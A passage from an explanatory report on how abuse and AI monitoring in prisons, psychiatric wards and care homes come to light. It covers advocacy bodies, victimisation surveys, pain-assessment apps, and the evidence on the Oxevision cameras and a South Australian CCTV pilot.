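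American protection and advocacy agencies can act sooner. Congress created them in 1975, after television reports exposed conditions at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with learning disabilities, and in 1986 extended their work to people with mental illness. There are now 57, covering every state and territory. Their staff can enter institutions, talk to residents in private and investigate suspected abuse. They normally need permission to read someone's records, but if the person cannot give it and has no guardian except the state, a complaint or good reason to suspect abuse is enough.

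The agencies can also sue. When officials in Virginia refused to hand over records about two deaths and an injury in state hospitals, the state's agency sued them in federal court, and in 2011 the Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. The amount of abuse the agencies prevent is difficult to measure because every state has one, so researchers cannot compare states with and without them.

Long-term care ombudsmen, whose experience of retaliation Caspi studied, visit American nursing homes and talk to residents who might never call to complain. In recent years they have handled around 200,000 complaints a year and recorded about 70% as fully or partly resolved to the resident's satisfaction. The ombudsmen judge whether a complaint is resolved, and a resident who is afraid may settle for little. They also normally need the resident's consent to pursue a case, so fear can still stop a complaint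 after an ombudsman has heard it.

In England, most detained psychiatric patients have had a right to an independent mental health advocate since 2009, but at first they usually had to hear about it from staff and then ask for an advocate. A 2012 national review led by Karen Newbigging found that the patients who most needed an advocate were often the least likely to get one. The Mental Health Act 2025 introduces opt-out advocacy. Hospitals will have to tell the advocacy service about each detained patient who qualifies, and an advocate will visit to ask whether the patient wants help, even if the patient hasn't requested it. If the patient is unable to decide, the advocate will consider whether help is in the patient's best interests. The government is introducing the Act in stages, so there is no good evidence yet on the effects of opt-out advocacy.

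A little evidence suggests that advocates can affect what happens to patients. In a study published in 2000, the psychiatrist Stephen Rosenman and colleagues compared 53 involuntary patients in Canberra who had a personal advocate with 52 who had only the usual legal help. Those with a personal advocate were more satisfied and had less than half the risk of another involuntary admission. It was a small study in one city, and it did not test whether advocates uncover mistreatment.

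| Body | What brings it in | Who has to agree | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, complaints | A complaint that has been through the prison's own process | The prisoner, who may have a representative | Investigate and recommend |
| Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, deaths | A death in custody | Nobody | Investigate and recommend |
| US protection and advocacy agency | A complaint, suspected abuse or a monitoring visit | Usually the person or a guardian, for access to records | Enter, investigate and sue |
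| US long-term care ombudsman | A visit or a complaint | Usually the resident or a representative | Negotiate, or refer the case to a regulator |
| English mental health advocate, opt-out | The hospital's notice about a detained patient | The patient, if able to decide | Put the patient's case and help with appeals |

All these services are short of money or time. In 1995 the US Institute of Medicine recommended one full-time paid ombudsman for every 2,000 long-term care beds. Even at that ratio, an ombudsman working 1,800 hours a year would have 54 minutes a year for each bed, including travel and paperwork. Congress gave the protection and advocacy agencies' mental health programme about $40 million in 2024, an average of roughly $700,000 per agency, which would not pay for many long court cases.

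Staff can also keep advocates from reaching patients. An opt-out system works only if the hospital notifies the advocacy service of each detention, and a nurse may tell the advocate, sometimes correctly, that a patient is too unwell for visitors. The service could compare the number of notices it receives with the number of detentions to check whether any patients were missed, but it would have more trouble telling whether a visit was postponed for good reason or to obstruct the advocate.

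Advocates can also misread the person they are trying to help. If a patient who does not speak keeps covering a camera, the patient may object to being watched or may dislike the red light. An advocate who guesses wrong may do more harm by being more persuasive than the patient. Families sometimes disagree with advocates. VOR, an American organisation of families, has long objected to protection and advocacy agencies bringing lawsuits that could close large institutions, because some residents and their guardians want the institutions to stay open.

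### Complaining about software nobody mentioned

A prisoner who has never heard of a risk score cannot file a grievance about it, even if the law gives a right to complain. Opt-out advocacy would be the most useful model. When a hospital tells the advocacy service about a new patient, it could also list the AI systems it uses on that patient and the decisions they affect. The advocate could then explain the list and ask what the patient thinks. This would help with a camera in the bedroom, which the patient can understand and may have strong views about, but less with a wrong score, because neither the patient nor the advocate would know it was wrong.

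To find wrong scores, somebody has to look at the records without first having a reason for suspicion. Protection and advocacy agencies have strong powers once they suspect abuse of a particular person, but a wrong score may look ordinary in a file. Their routine monitoring visits are a better precedent. On such a visit, an advocate could, with patients' permission, compare a sample of scores with the patients' accounts and records of the same events.

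Deadlines would also need to change. Federal prisoners normally have 20 days after an event to file a formal grievance. If software wrongly linked a prisoner to a gang in January and the prisoner discovered this the following year, the deadline would have passed. It would be fairer to count the 20 days from when the prisoner finds out. The institution would then have to keep the score, the data behind it and the software version for much longer than it might otherwise. The missing footage in the ombudsman's bulletin shows how a prison's failure to keep evidence can hamper an investigation.

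Requiring people to complain internally first makes sense for AI problems that staff can fix quickly, such as a camera pointed at a toilet. It makes less sense when staff cannot explain or change a score from a vendor's AI system. An independent body should be able to take those complaints directly and question the vendor.

A complaints system should also be able to look beyond the person who complained. The ombudsman already makes the same recommendations repeatedly, and a software error could affect every institution that uses the same version. If an advocate gets one prisoner's score corrected, the vendor should have to find out who else is affected by the same error, including people who have never heard of the software.

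## Surveys and interviews with people in institutions, and ways to hear those who cannot speak

Advocates can hear about mistreatment that nobody has formally complained about, but they meet only some of the people in an institution. A confidential survey of a random sample can estimate how common a harm is, including among people who have never told anyone. Some of the largest such surveys are of American prisoners and cover sexual abuse, which victims have strong reasons to keep quiet about.

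### Asking prisoners in private

Interviewers visited 177 state and federal prisons for *Sexual Victimization in Prisons Reported by Inmates, 2023–24* (Field, Lauger and Kottke-Weaver, 2025). The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), which runs the survey, picked the prisons at random, giving larger ones a higher chance, and then picked prisoners at random from each prison's roster.

An interviewer asked background questions for about two minutes. The prisoner then answered the rest alone on a touchscreen and heard the questions through headphones, which also helped people who read poorly. A random 5 percent of prisoners received a different questionnaire, on subjects such as visits and childhood, so nobody else could be sure which questions a particular prisoner was answering.

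Field and colleagues estimate that 4.1 percent of prisoners had experienced sexual victimisation in the past year, or since arriving if that was more recent. About 2.3 percent reported abuse by another prisoner and 2.2 percent reported sexual contact with staff. All sexual contact with staff counts as victimisation because prisoners cannot legally consent to it. *Sexual Victimization Reported by Adult Correctional Authorities, 2019–2020* (Buehler and Kottke-Weaver, 2024) gives the allegations that prison authorities recorded. The table leaves out verbal harassment, which the prisoner survey does not measure.

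| Alleged perpetrator | Prisoners reporting it in the survey, 2023–24 | Allegations on record, 2020 | Substantiated, 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | 26,600 | 6,192 | 358 |
| Another prisoner | 28,100 | 6,533 | 327 |

In both rows, the survey figure is more than four times the number of allegations and roughly 80 times the number that investigators substantiated. This comparison is rough because the survey counts people, the records count allegations, and 2020 was a pandemic year. The official definition of staff misconduct is also wider, as it includes voyeurism and indecent exposure, but that should narrow the gap. Nobody can check the survey answers, and Field and colleagues accept that some may be false and that some victims may have stayed silent even on the touchscreen.

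*Sexual Victimization Reported by Former State Prisoners, 2008* (Beck and Johnson, 2012) helps to explain the gap. It uses answers from 18,526 people on parole, whom prison staff could no longer easily punish. Of those abused by another prisoner, 37 percent had told staff about at least one incident. Of those who had sexual contact with staff, only 6 percent had reported any. Most of this second group described the contact as willing, but even among those who described it as unwilling, only 21 percent had reported any. These percentages come close to measuring the reporting rate directly, but they are a little too high because a person who reported one assault out of five counts as having reported.

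Of the prisoners who were victimized by another prisoner and never told staff, 70 percent did not want anyone to know, 43 percent thought staff would not investigate and 41 percent feared that staff would punish them. Of those who told staff, 37 percent said the prison did nothing, 29 percent said they were written up themselves and 34 percent went into segregation or protective housing, so the fear of punishment had some basis. About half of all these victims had told another prisoner, and 1.4 percent had used a telephone hotline. The survey predates the national standards on prison rape that the US government issued in 2012. Recorded allegations more than doubled after that, so prisoners may be more willing to report now.

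Official records can show higher figures than a survey. *Sexual Victimization Reported by Youth in Juvenile Facilities, 2018* (Smith and Stroop, 2019) found that 7.1 percent of young people in custody reported victimisation, including 5.8 percent who reported victimisation by staff. For the same year, *Sexual Victimization Reported by Juvenile Justice Authorities, 2013-18* (Maruschak and Buehler, 2021) gives 107 allegations for every 1,000 young people in state systems, compared with the survey's 71 victims per 1,000. Both figures can be right, because one young person can make several allegations and many young people may pass through a facility in a year.

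Participation in the youth survey also depended heavily on who had to give permission. Where administrators could consent on a young person's behalf, 71.5 percent of the sample took part, compared with 34 percent where a parent had to consent. The parental consent rule was meant to protect children, but it left out most of those it applied to.

### What a survey can and cannot do for a regulator

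A survey can direct a regulator to a particular prison. At Bedford Hills, a women's prison in New York, 18.6 percent of prisoners reported victimisation, compared with 5.4 percent across women's prisons. Only 108 women there completed the questionnaire, but even the low end of the margin of error, 12.6 percent, is more than twice the average. But the answers are anonymous, so investigators cannot use them to find a victim or a perpetrator.

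The survey also misses people. About 44 percent of eligible prisoners did not take part, mostly because they refused. Tennessee would not let its four selected prisons participate. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) excluded 534 sampled prisoners who were mentally or physically unable to do an interview, and a whole facility where most people were too ill to consent. The survey runs only "as funding permits", according to BJS's *National Inmate Survey (NIS)* (2009), so twelve years passed between the last two rounds. BJS found that over that time reports of abuse by staff did not change significantly in prisons but rose from 1.8 to 2.3 percent in local jails.

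HM Inspectorate of Prisons surveys prisoners to help its inspectors decide what to look into. Its researchers take the day's list of prisoners, ordered by cell, and draw a random sample large enough to represent the whole prison. In a small prison they may ask everybody. They hand out paper questionnaires themselves, explain that nobody has to take part, and come back to collect the answers in sealed envelopes. Prisoners who struggle to read can have an interview instead. The researchers do not replace people who refuse, since volunteers might differ from the people originally chosen.

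This method is less private than a touchscreen and headphones, because a cellmate may be watching, but it is cheap enough to use at every full inspection. Inspectors could easily add questions about AI, at least to measure how many prisoners know that a risk score exists.

### What patients and residents think of cameras

Studies of people's views on AI monitoring are much smaller. One of the more careful studies took place at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in southern England that uses Oxevision, a vision-based monitoring system from Oxehealth. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (Dewa, Broyd and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 patients and 12 staff. Two patients helped write the interview questions and interpret the answers.

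Most interviewees found the system acceptable, with reservations about privacy. Most patients preferred it to physical checks, in which staff came to the bedroom window every 15 minutes and sometimes shone a light in their eyes. But most said they had no choice about how staff watched them. One patient always changed his clothes in the bathroom. Another had told a friend that staff could not see him in his room, and later realised that they might have watched him pray. Several people brought up a patient who had died in his room despite the system, and one of them attributed the death to a blind spot.

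The researchers came from Imperial College London, including a publicly funded patient safety centre, and from the NHS trust that runs Broadmoor. Patients received £5 each. They had to be able to consent, speak fluent English and be safe to interview, and ten of the twelve were on rehabilitation wards. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who had just arrived or were very unwell. Patients and staff said that being watched could make new arrivals paranoid.

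Two critics, Porter and Edwards, objected that the paper misrepresented the system by repeating staff's reassurances that the camera was not recording all the time. *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* (Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026) replies that the researchers had to report what people told them, and that they had themselves pointed out how poorly patients and staff understood the camera. That is a fair defence of the reporting, but it makes the main finding harder to interpret. If a patient accepts the camera because a nurse described it incompletely, he has not really accepted it.

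Broadmoor's patients were talking about a system they lived with, but *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (Gooding, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online workshop held in Australia in 2021, when such systems were not yet widespread on psychiatric wards there. The researchers found the 16 participants mostly through their own networks. They included seven nurses or nursing academics, two hospital managers, two employees of a vendor and three people who had used mental health services. The managers and vendor employees mostly talked about safety, while the nurses were cautious but interested. The service users worried about privacy and coercion, and one said that no electronic monitoring could show staff that "my hope was just crushed". Some participants rejected the whole idea of trading privacy against safety, a view people cannot express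 if they are asked only whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Patients also disagree about ordinary CCTV in bedrooms at night. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review, describes some patients who felt safer or slept better because staff came in less often, and others who could not relax. In some cases staff filmed patients outside the agreed hours or without consent.

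Care home residents have been asked for their views even less. *Fall Prevention Using the Fall TIPS Toolkit and Video‐Based Monitoring* notes that researchers studying remote video monitoring have mostly asked staff, and that patients, residents and families are underrepresented. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* describes one survey in which 91 percent of staff considered the cameras unobtrusive, and patients and families found them less intrusive than an observer in the room. The number of respondents was not reported.

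Dementia Australia's *Video surveillance in residential aged care* (2022) opposes blanket video surveillance. The charity says that a resident may sign a waiver on admission and later forget it or change their mind, and that someone with dementia may not understand a sign about cameras. It accepts that opinions differ, and quotes a person with dementia who would like the option "because it doesn't suit everyone".

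### Why the person asking matters

A patient who wants to go home may reasonably avoid criticising the ward's new equipment to a nurse whose notes could affect his discharge. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients dislike a camera and 20 of those 40 hide this from staff. Staff who surveyed the patients would record 80 percent acceptance when the true figure was 60 percent. A vendor's researcher has no power over a patient's discharge, but the patient may not know that. The vendor can also choose which wards to study and which results to advertise.

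The choice of question can also make a system look better than it is. Many people would prefer a camera to a torch in the face every 15 minutes, but some might prefer a quieter way of checking, or fewer checks. A researcher who asks people to choose only between the camera and the torch will find more support for cameras than one who also offers the other options.

Gooding and colleagues cite a review that found nine studies of these systems on psychiatric wards, all British. Eight declared conflicts of interest, and the review rated all eight low quality. The exception was the Broadmoor study, although some of its researchers worked for the trust that was using the system. We cannot tell from these studies how much more critical patients would be if somebody independent asked them. The findings may still be true, and a vendor may be the only organisation willing to pay for early research.

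Researchers could measure how the interviewer affects patients' answers by randomly assigning patients to a nurse or an outsider. They could also ask again after discharge, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics did with former prisoners. In that survey, 7.5 percent reported abuse in a state prison, compared with 4.8 percent in an earlier survey of people still inside. But the former prisoners were describing an average of 39 months rather than 8, so the difference does not prove that they were more candid after release. Some former patients have described bedroom cameras to the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths in Essex mental health care.

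### Relatives, observers and pictures

None of these methods works for a person who cannot answer questions. The usual substitute is a proxy report, an account of the person's experience from a relative, carer or other observer. Proxies tend to agree with the person fairly well about visible things, such as whether the person can walk, but less well about feelings. Studies of dementia commonly find that relatives and staff rate a person's quality of life lower than the person does.

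Residents and the people who answer for them may be judging different things. In a 2006 study of residential homes in England, Juanita Hoe and colleagues found that residents with dementia rated their lives lower when they were depressed or anxious. Staff ratings depended more on how much help residents needed and how difficult their behaviour was. Staff could therefore think that a quiet, frightened resident who needs little help is doing well. A daughter who agrees to a bedroom camera may be expressing her own worry about falls. That worry matters, but it is not evidence that her mother would want the camera.

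When people cannot answer questions, observers can record what they do. In Dementia Care Mapping, which Tom Kitwood and Kathleen Bredin developed at the University of Bradford, a trained observer sits in a communal area for up to six hours and watches about five residents. Every five minutes the observer notes what each resident is doing and scores their mood and engagement from −5 to +5. The observer also records when staff comfort or belittle someone. Six hours with five residents produces 360 observations, which can show, for instance, that one woman spends most of the day distressed or ignored. CQC inspectors use a shorter method based on similar ideas.

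Observation picks up neglect that residents cannot describe, but observers stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms, and staff know they are being watched. Observation alone may not change much. A trial in 50 English care homes tested mapping by the homes' own staff and found no reduction in residents' agitation, although many homes did not complete all the planned rounds.

Some people who cannot hold a conversation can still answer with pictures. With Talking Mats, which Joan Murphy and colleagues developed at the University of Stirling, an interviewer offers picture cards one at a time, and the person places each one under a symbol for happy, unsure or unhappy. In a 2007 study of 31 people with dementia, Murphy's team found that participants communicated more effectively this way than in ordinary conversation. However, the developers were testing their own method, and people with very advanced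 dementia may not be able to use it. The person can also comment only on the cards provided, so an interviewer who wants to know about a bedroom camera needs a picture of one, and preferably a card for the night staff as well.

### Software that reports pain

For people who can do none of this, a carer can use an app such as PainChek. The app analyses a few seconds of facial video for nine movements, such as a lowered brow. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about sounds, movement, behaviour and physical condition. Each positive item scores one point. A total of 7 to 11 means mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

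PainChek's AI contributes at most 9 of the 42 points. If the carer ticks nothing, a resident who shows every facial sign on the list still scores only 9, which counts as mild pain. This makes PainChek closer to a structured checklist with an automated section than to a machine that detects pain.

In an early validation study in 2017, Mustafa Atee and colleagues made 353 paired assessments of 40 Australian care home residents with dementia. The app's scores had a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect) with those from the Abbey Pain Scale, an established checklist that staff fill in by watching the resident. That is a strong result for a new instrument, though the app's inventors took part in the research and had a commercial interest in the app. Both methods also rely on observation, so they may both miss pain in a resident who lies still and shows no expression.

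Researchers can test the software more strictly by comparing scores before and during something known to hurt, such as changing a wound dressing, or by checking whether scores fall after a painkiller. They should also test each part of the software on the people it is for. Babak Taati and colleagues found in 2019 that several programs for locating facial features were less accurate on older people with dementia than on healthy people of similar age. They did not test PainChek, but any software that analyzes faces could have this problem.

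### Who controls the interpreter

There is a serious case for using AI to give such people a voice. Staff often miss pain in people with dementia and may treat the resulting shouting or hitting as bad behaviour, sometimes with sedatives. An app that prompts a tired carer to check a resident's face for signs of pain could lead to a painkiller instead. The app also keeps a dated record of pain scores. If a man's scores rise whenever he returns from the bathroom with a particular worker, an advocate could notice the pattern even though the man cannot explain it.

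The objection is that the institution would control the interpreter. Staff decide when to point the phone at him and how to answer most of the questions, and the home keeps the results. A worker who has hurt him can skip his assessment that evening. The home could also use a low score to dismiss a daughter who says her father is in pain, and a number may look more objective than her judgment, even though she has known him for thirty years.

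Disability services have before mistaken a helper's words for those of a person who does not speak. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the person's hand or arm while the person types. The fluent messages delighted families, but some accused relatives of sexual abuse. In the 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed answer repeatedly named what the helper had seen. Most helpers did not realise that they were writing the messages themselves.

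A communication aid with a language model could introduce a similar error without anyone touching the person's hand. Suppose a resident selects the symbols for "night", "man" and "hurt". The software might produce "A man hurt me last night" or "My leg hurt in the night and a man helped me". Either sentence would sound like testimony, so the aid should keep the original symbols, show more than one possible meaning and let the person reject them all.

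Pain-assessment software needs different safeguards because the person being assessed may not be able to correct its scores. The home could automatically send a relative or advocate every score and a note of any assessment that staff skipped. Someone from outside could also visit at unpredictable times and repeat the whole assessment. If the visitor regularly found pain where staff had recorded none, the home would have to explain the difference, without the resident having to complain.

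## Trials and evaluations of AI monitoring on wards and in care homes

Most research on whether bedroom cameras prevent injuries concerns Oxevision, the system used at Broadmoor, which its maker Oxehealth has sold under the name LIO since 2025. By 2022, about half of the National Health Service (NHS) mental health trusts in England had installed it. Researchers have mostly compared wards before and after installation, and two statisticians reviewed this research in public at the Lampard Inquiry in July 2026. An older pilot in Australian care homes produced thousands of false alerts.

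### From camera to alert

Oxehealth began in 2012 as a spin-out from the University of Oxford and first tried its technology in baby monitors, according to REF 2021's *Impact case study (REF3)*. Its camera sits in a secure housing on the bedroom wall and detects infrared light, so it also works at night. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the skin, slightly changing how much light it reflects. Software can detect this flicker on exposed skin and can estimate breathing from chest movement. A flicker that repeats 1.2 times a second means a pulse of 72 beats a minute.

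The patient has to keep fairly still, because rolling over changes the picture far more than a heartbeat does. Oxehealth specifies that its readings are accurate to within 3 beats a minute for pulses between 50 and 130, and 2 breaths a minute for breathing rates between 8 and 39. Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at the University of Oxford, told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that under the right conditions the readings can be comparable to those that staff take. But researchers had tested the technology only within a certain range of skin tones, and tattoos can interfere with it. Christodoulou added that the studies in mental health settings did not report patients' skin colour.

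Oxehealth's vital-signs software takes spot readings of pulse and breathing, and does not raise an alarm if they reach dangerous levels. Alerts come from separate activity software, which tracks where patients are and whether they are moving. It can notify staff that someone has spent a long time in the bathroom or by a doorway, which may be a sign of self-harm, or that a frail patient is getting out of bed. Oxehealth has registered the vital-signs software as a medical device but not the activity software.

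Staff receive alerts on tablets and on a monitor in the nurses' station. In the version hospitals were using in 2022, staff could then watch up to 15 seconds of blurred video before deciding whether to go to the room. The system has no microphone. Hospitals can choose to keep clear video for up to 24 hours to help review serious incidents, according to Oxehealth's *Oxevision is a tool that helps staff care for patients more safely*.

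### Why hospitals want it

On many wards, staff must check patients every 15 minutes, including at night. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, the Broadmoor study, cites research linking these checks to insomnia, agitation and suicidal behaviour. The checks also leave gaps. If a nurse looks in exactly every 15 minutes, an incident that starts at a random moment will go unseen for an average of seven and a half minutes, unless somebody hears it. A bathroom alert might bring the nurse sooner.

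Hospitals also hope to need less one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with one patient at all times. It is expensive, many patients find it oppressive, and it often falls to agency workers who don't know the patient. About 17 percent of nursing posts on English mental health wards were vacant when Malcolm and colleagues (2022) published their *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system*. They cite surveys and interviews on 22 wards in eight trusts, where staff thought Oxevision had made patients safer and night checks less intrusive. One trust reported a 26 percent fall in restraint on four psychiatric intensive care units, according to CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025).

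These are good reasons to try the system. A patient who finally sleeps through the night benefits even if the number of injuries on the ward stays the same. But a trust that buys cameras often makes other changes at the same time, so staff cannot easily tell which one helped.

### Before and after the cameras

The first three studies in the table all took place at Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust.

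| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2022 | One men's intensive care ward; 31 patients | 12 months before and 12 after | Fewer assaults and less rapid tranquillisation; fall in bedroom assaults not statistically significant |
| Wright and Singh, 2022 | Two dementia wards; cameras in 12 of 24 bedrooms | 12 months before and 22 after | Night-time falls down 48%; one-to-one hours down 71% |
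| Ndebele and colleagues, 2024 | Two acute wards with cameras and two without | Before and after, against the control wards | Bedroom self-harm down 44% and ligature incidents down 48%, relative to controls |
| Kekic and colleagues, 2024 (retracted) | Seven wards in four trusts | Pooled results, relative to controls | Self-harm down 39% |
| Kekic and colleagues, 2026 | Six trusts | Pooled results, before and after | "Promising association" with fewer safety incidents |

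*Non-contact health monitoring to support care in a psychiatric intensive care unit* (Ndebele, Wright and colleagues, 2022) looked at assaults and at rapid tranquillisation (quickly sedating a very disturbed patient). Two of the four authors worked for Oxehealth, and another company employee helped compile and analyse the data. The study had only 31 patients, so the discharge of one or two violent men could account for much of the improvement. The authors acknowledged the small sample and the lack of a control group. Donnelly and Christodoulou thought it a useful first study that deserved little weight as evidence.

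Wright and Singh's dementia study has the same basic weakness. Night-time falls dropped from 1.14 per patient to 0.59. Falls of moderate severity dropped from seven to one, but Oxehealth acknowledges in *Oxevision Evidence* that there were too few for a significance test. The largest change was in one-to-one observation, but Wright and Singh did not analyse it further because the hospital had changed its policy during the study.

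*Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (Ndebele, Wright and colleagues, 2024) improved on this by adding two control wards. Oxehealth employees were again involved. Bedroom self-harm fell by 22 percent on the wards with cameras, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the margin of error included an increase. The study's headline figure was a 44 percent reduction relative to the control wards, where self-harm rose. If each pair of wards had started with 100 incidents, the camera wards would have ended with 78, which is 44 percent fewer than the roughly 139 on the control wards.

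That calculation is legitimate if the control wards show what would have happened without cameras. But nobody knows why self-harm rose on those wards, and the researchers did not choose at random which wards got the system. Chua and colleagues objected in a published criticism that comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another exaggerates the apparent effect. Donnelly and Christodoulou agreed that this was fair, but Donnelly added that the same pattern across many wards would make the 22 percent reduction much more impressive. The finding on ligatures is somewhat stronger, because *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* reports that those incidents also fell significantly on the camera wards alone.

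Small self-harm studies are particularly vulnerable to chance because a few patients can account for most incidents. If one woman on a ward harms herself 60 times in a year and the other patients harm themselves 90 times combined, her discharge would cut the annual total by 40 percent, whether or not the ward used a camera.

### Pooling the trusts

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, can reduce this problem. According to Oxehealth, the first one on Oxevision, by Kekic and colleagues, covered four trusts and found a 39 percent fall in self-harm relative to control wards. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, called it "a flawed piece of research" that mixed dissimilar data from different wards and trusts. Kekic and colleagues had themselves advised caution because the analysis included only seven wards and self-harm rates varied widely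 between patients, especially on one control ward.

The journal later retracted the study over a conflict of interest. Some authors worked for Oxehealth and had listed this in their affiliations, but not under competing interests. The journal removes names and affiliations before peer review, so the reviewers did not know. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. The retraction concerned disclosure and does not show that the figures were wrong.

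In 2026, Kekic and colleagues published a new meta-analysis with more data, covering self-harm, falls, assaults, restraint and rapid tranquillisation. They described an association, said they could not prove that the system had caused it, and asked for studies with better controls. Christodoulou's main concern was that their method assumed Oxevision has the same true effect in every trust, with results differing only by chance. They had not formally tested this assumption, which is a strong one because wards differ in their patients, their staffing and how staff respond to alerts.

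The campaign group Stop Oxevision promotes a statistical critique whose title says that a meta-analysis found no significant association between Oxevision and four of five safety measures. Even if that is right, the system may have no effect on those measures, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

### Where the savings come from

Malcolm and colleagues built a spreadsheet model to estimate how much money Oxevision would save. Oxehealth paid for the model through the consultancy that employed three of the five authors, and the other two had led the clinical research on the system. The team estimated annual savings of £29,827 (£272 per patient) for an average 16-bed acute ward and £294,501 (£4,591 per patient) for a dementia ward. Across England, the estimated savings came to £22.3 million a year for acute wards and £63.3 million for dementia wards.

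The saving on acute wards depends on a 20 percent reduction in one-to-one observation, taken from a study that was then unpublished. The confidence interval for that figure ran from a 36 percent reduction to a 13 percent increase. When Malcolm and colleagues left one-to-one observation out of the model, the saving disappeared.

Much of the saving is also in staff time, which does not reduce the hospital's bills unless it books fewer agency shifts. For the system to pay for itself on an acute ward, one-to-one observation would have to fall by 7 percent if all staff time is counted, or by 33 percent if only cash is counted. The expected reduction in the model is 20 percent, so an acute ward that installed Oxevision and got exactly that reduction would spend more cash than it saved, though its nurses would have more time.

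The dementia-ward estimate may be less reliable than it looks, because its largest component is the 71 percent reduction that Wright and Singh had declined to analyse further. Malcolm and colleagues treated that reduction as statistically significant, so they did not test the model without it. Oxehealth says on its evidence page that no significance test was possible for what appears to be the same reduction, worth 7,810 clinical hours a year on two wards.

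Three other economic analyses all had declared conflicts of interest. In one, on psychiatric intensive care, the annual saving per ward fell from about £72,000 to £1,140 when one-to-one observation was excluded. In another, Oxehealth analysed the data and the consultants never saw them. A journal retracted the third, by Buckley and colleagues, on 15 July 2026, eight days before the statisticians gave evidence. The editors' reasons included inconsistent data sources, possible bias in selecting data and the authors' lack of full access to the clinical data. Oxehealth had also taken part in the decision to publish.

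The Lampard Inquiry has repeatedly heard that Oxevision should not replace one-to-one observation, which seems to conflict with estimates that rely on reducing it. Both could be right if the system calmed wards or prevented incidents, so that fewer patients needed one-to-one observation, but no study has established that this happens.

### What the statisticians concluded

Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed 45 papers for the inquiry and found "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision and similar systems on mental health wards. They judged the technology feasible but found no strong independent evidence that it is clinically effective, safer, acceptable to patients or worth the money. They found low to moderate support for the narrower claim that it may improve some safety outcomes. None of the papers was a randomised trial on a mental health ward, and the reviewers called for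 independent, randomised and properly controlled research.

About a third of the papers had a conflict of interest when they were written. The statisticians did not find these papers systematically more favourable, but they had too few comparable results to detect much. Donnelly also pointed out that companies often take part in good research, provided there are safeguards such as publishing the analysis plan in advance or not telling the analyst which group had the treatment.

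Oxehealth's barrister, Fiona Scolding, argued that clinicians often rely on observational studies, that there are too few mental health wards for very large trials, and that withholding a treatment known to work can be unethical. Donnelly accepted the first point and agreed that the patient population is smaller. On the third, she replied that the ethical problem would arise if there were compelling evidence of benefit, which is different from not yet knowing. Her reply seems right. About half of England's trusts managed without the system in 2022, so leaving some wards without it for a year would not have been unusual.

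A systematic review of 32 studies of surveillance on mental health wards also found too little evidence that it improves safety or reduces costs. The review that the CQC commissioned noted that much of the evidence came from people with a particular view of the technology. In July 2025, an internal review at the London trust NELFT found insufficient evidence that Oxevision had achieved its aims there and recommended removing it from bedrooms, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026).

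The reductions in falls and ligature incidents may be real, and studies this small could easily miss a modest benefit. But a hospital that has bought Oxevision still can't tell from these studies whether its patients are safer.

### The South Australian pilot

The care-home trial that the Oakden scandal helped prompt ran from March 2021 to March 2022 at two state-run sites: Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. A local technology company supplied the system, the federal government contributed money and the consultancy PwC evaluated the results, according to SA Health's *Evaluation of the CCTV Pilot Project*. Cameras and microphones fed software designed to detect falls, calls for help, screams and people needing assistance.

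The state health department and the two sites had expected about 10 false alerts a day. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports that they got more than 12,000 over the year, or about 33 a day. Many came when care workers crouched to help a resident move and the software mistook this for a fall. The software was also too sensitive to noise, and it could not tell people from objects until the company fixed the problem.

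Staff would have spent 600 hours checking false alerts if each check took three minutes. The software improved during the year, but in the final months staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one they did not answer was for a real fall.

PwC could not establish that the system made any material difference to the quality or safety of care. The state's health minister called it a "botched rollout". Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) cites the trial as a sign that surveillance may disrupt care and make it worse. Residents were mostly untroubled by the false alerts, and some liked the extra attention.

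PwC did not assess what the technology could do, and thought the project had allowed too little time to adapt the software to a care home. The pilot is more than four years old, and fall detection has very probably improved since. But the pilot is still a good example of what can happen when a home switches on a detector throughout the building before trying it in a few rooms.

### Why most alerts are false

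Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if the event it detects is rare. For example, a home might have 40 residents, with each resident and the staff around them together making 50 movements a day that look a little like a fall, such as sitting down heavily or kneeling to tie a shoe. That makes 2,000 such movements a day, or 200,000 in 100 days, during which residents might have 20 real falls.

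Suppose the software detects 95 percent of falls and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other movements. In 100 days it will catch 19 falls and raise 2,000 false alerts, so less than 1 alert in 100 will be real. The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are real = real events detected / (real events detected + false alerts)

| Ordinary movements wrongly flagged | False alerts in 100 days | Falls detected | Share of alerts that are real |
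|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 19 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 19 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 19 | 49% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first version as 99 percent accurate even though it would send staff on 20 wasted trips a day. Buyers should therefore ask how many false alerts to expect per resident per day in a similar home, and how many falls the software will miss.

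The vendor can reduce false alerts by making the software wait, for instance until someone has been on the floor for 30 seconds. This should filter out most kneeling care workers. The short delay seems worthwhile for falls but would be harder to justify for someone who is choking.

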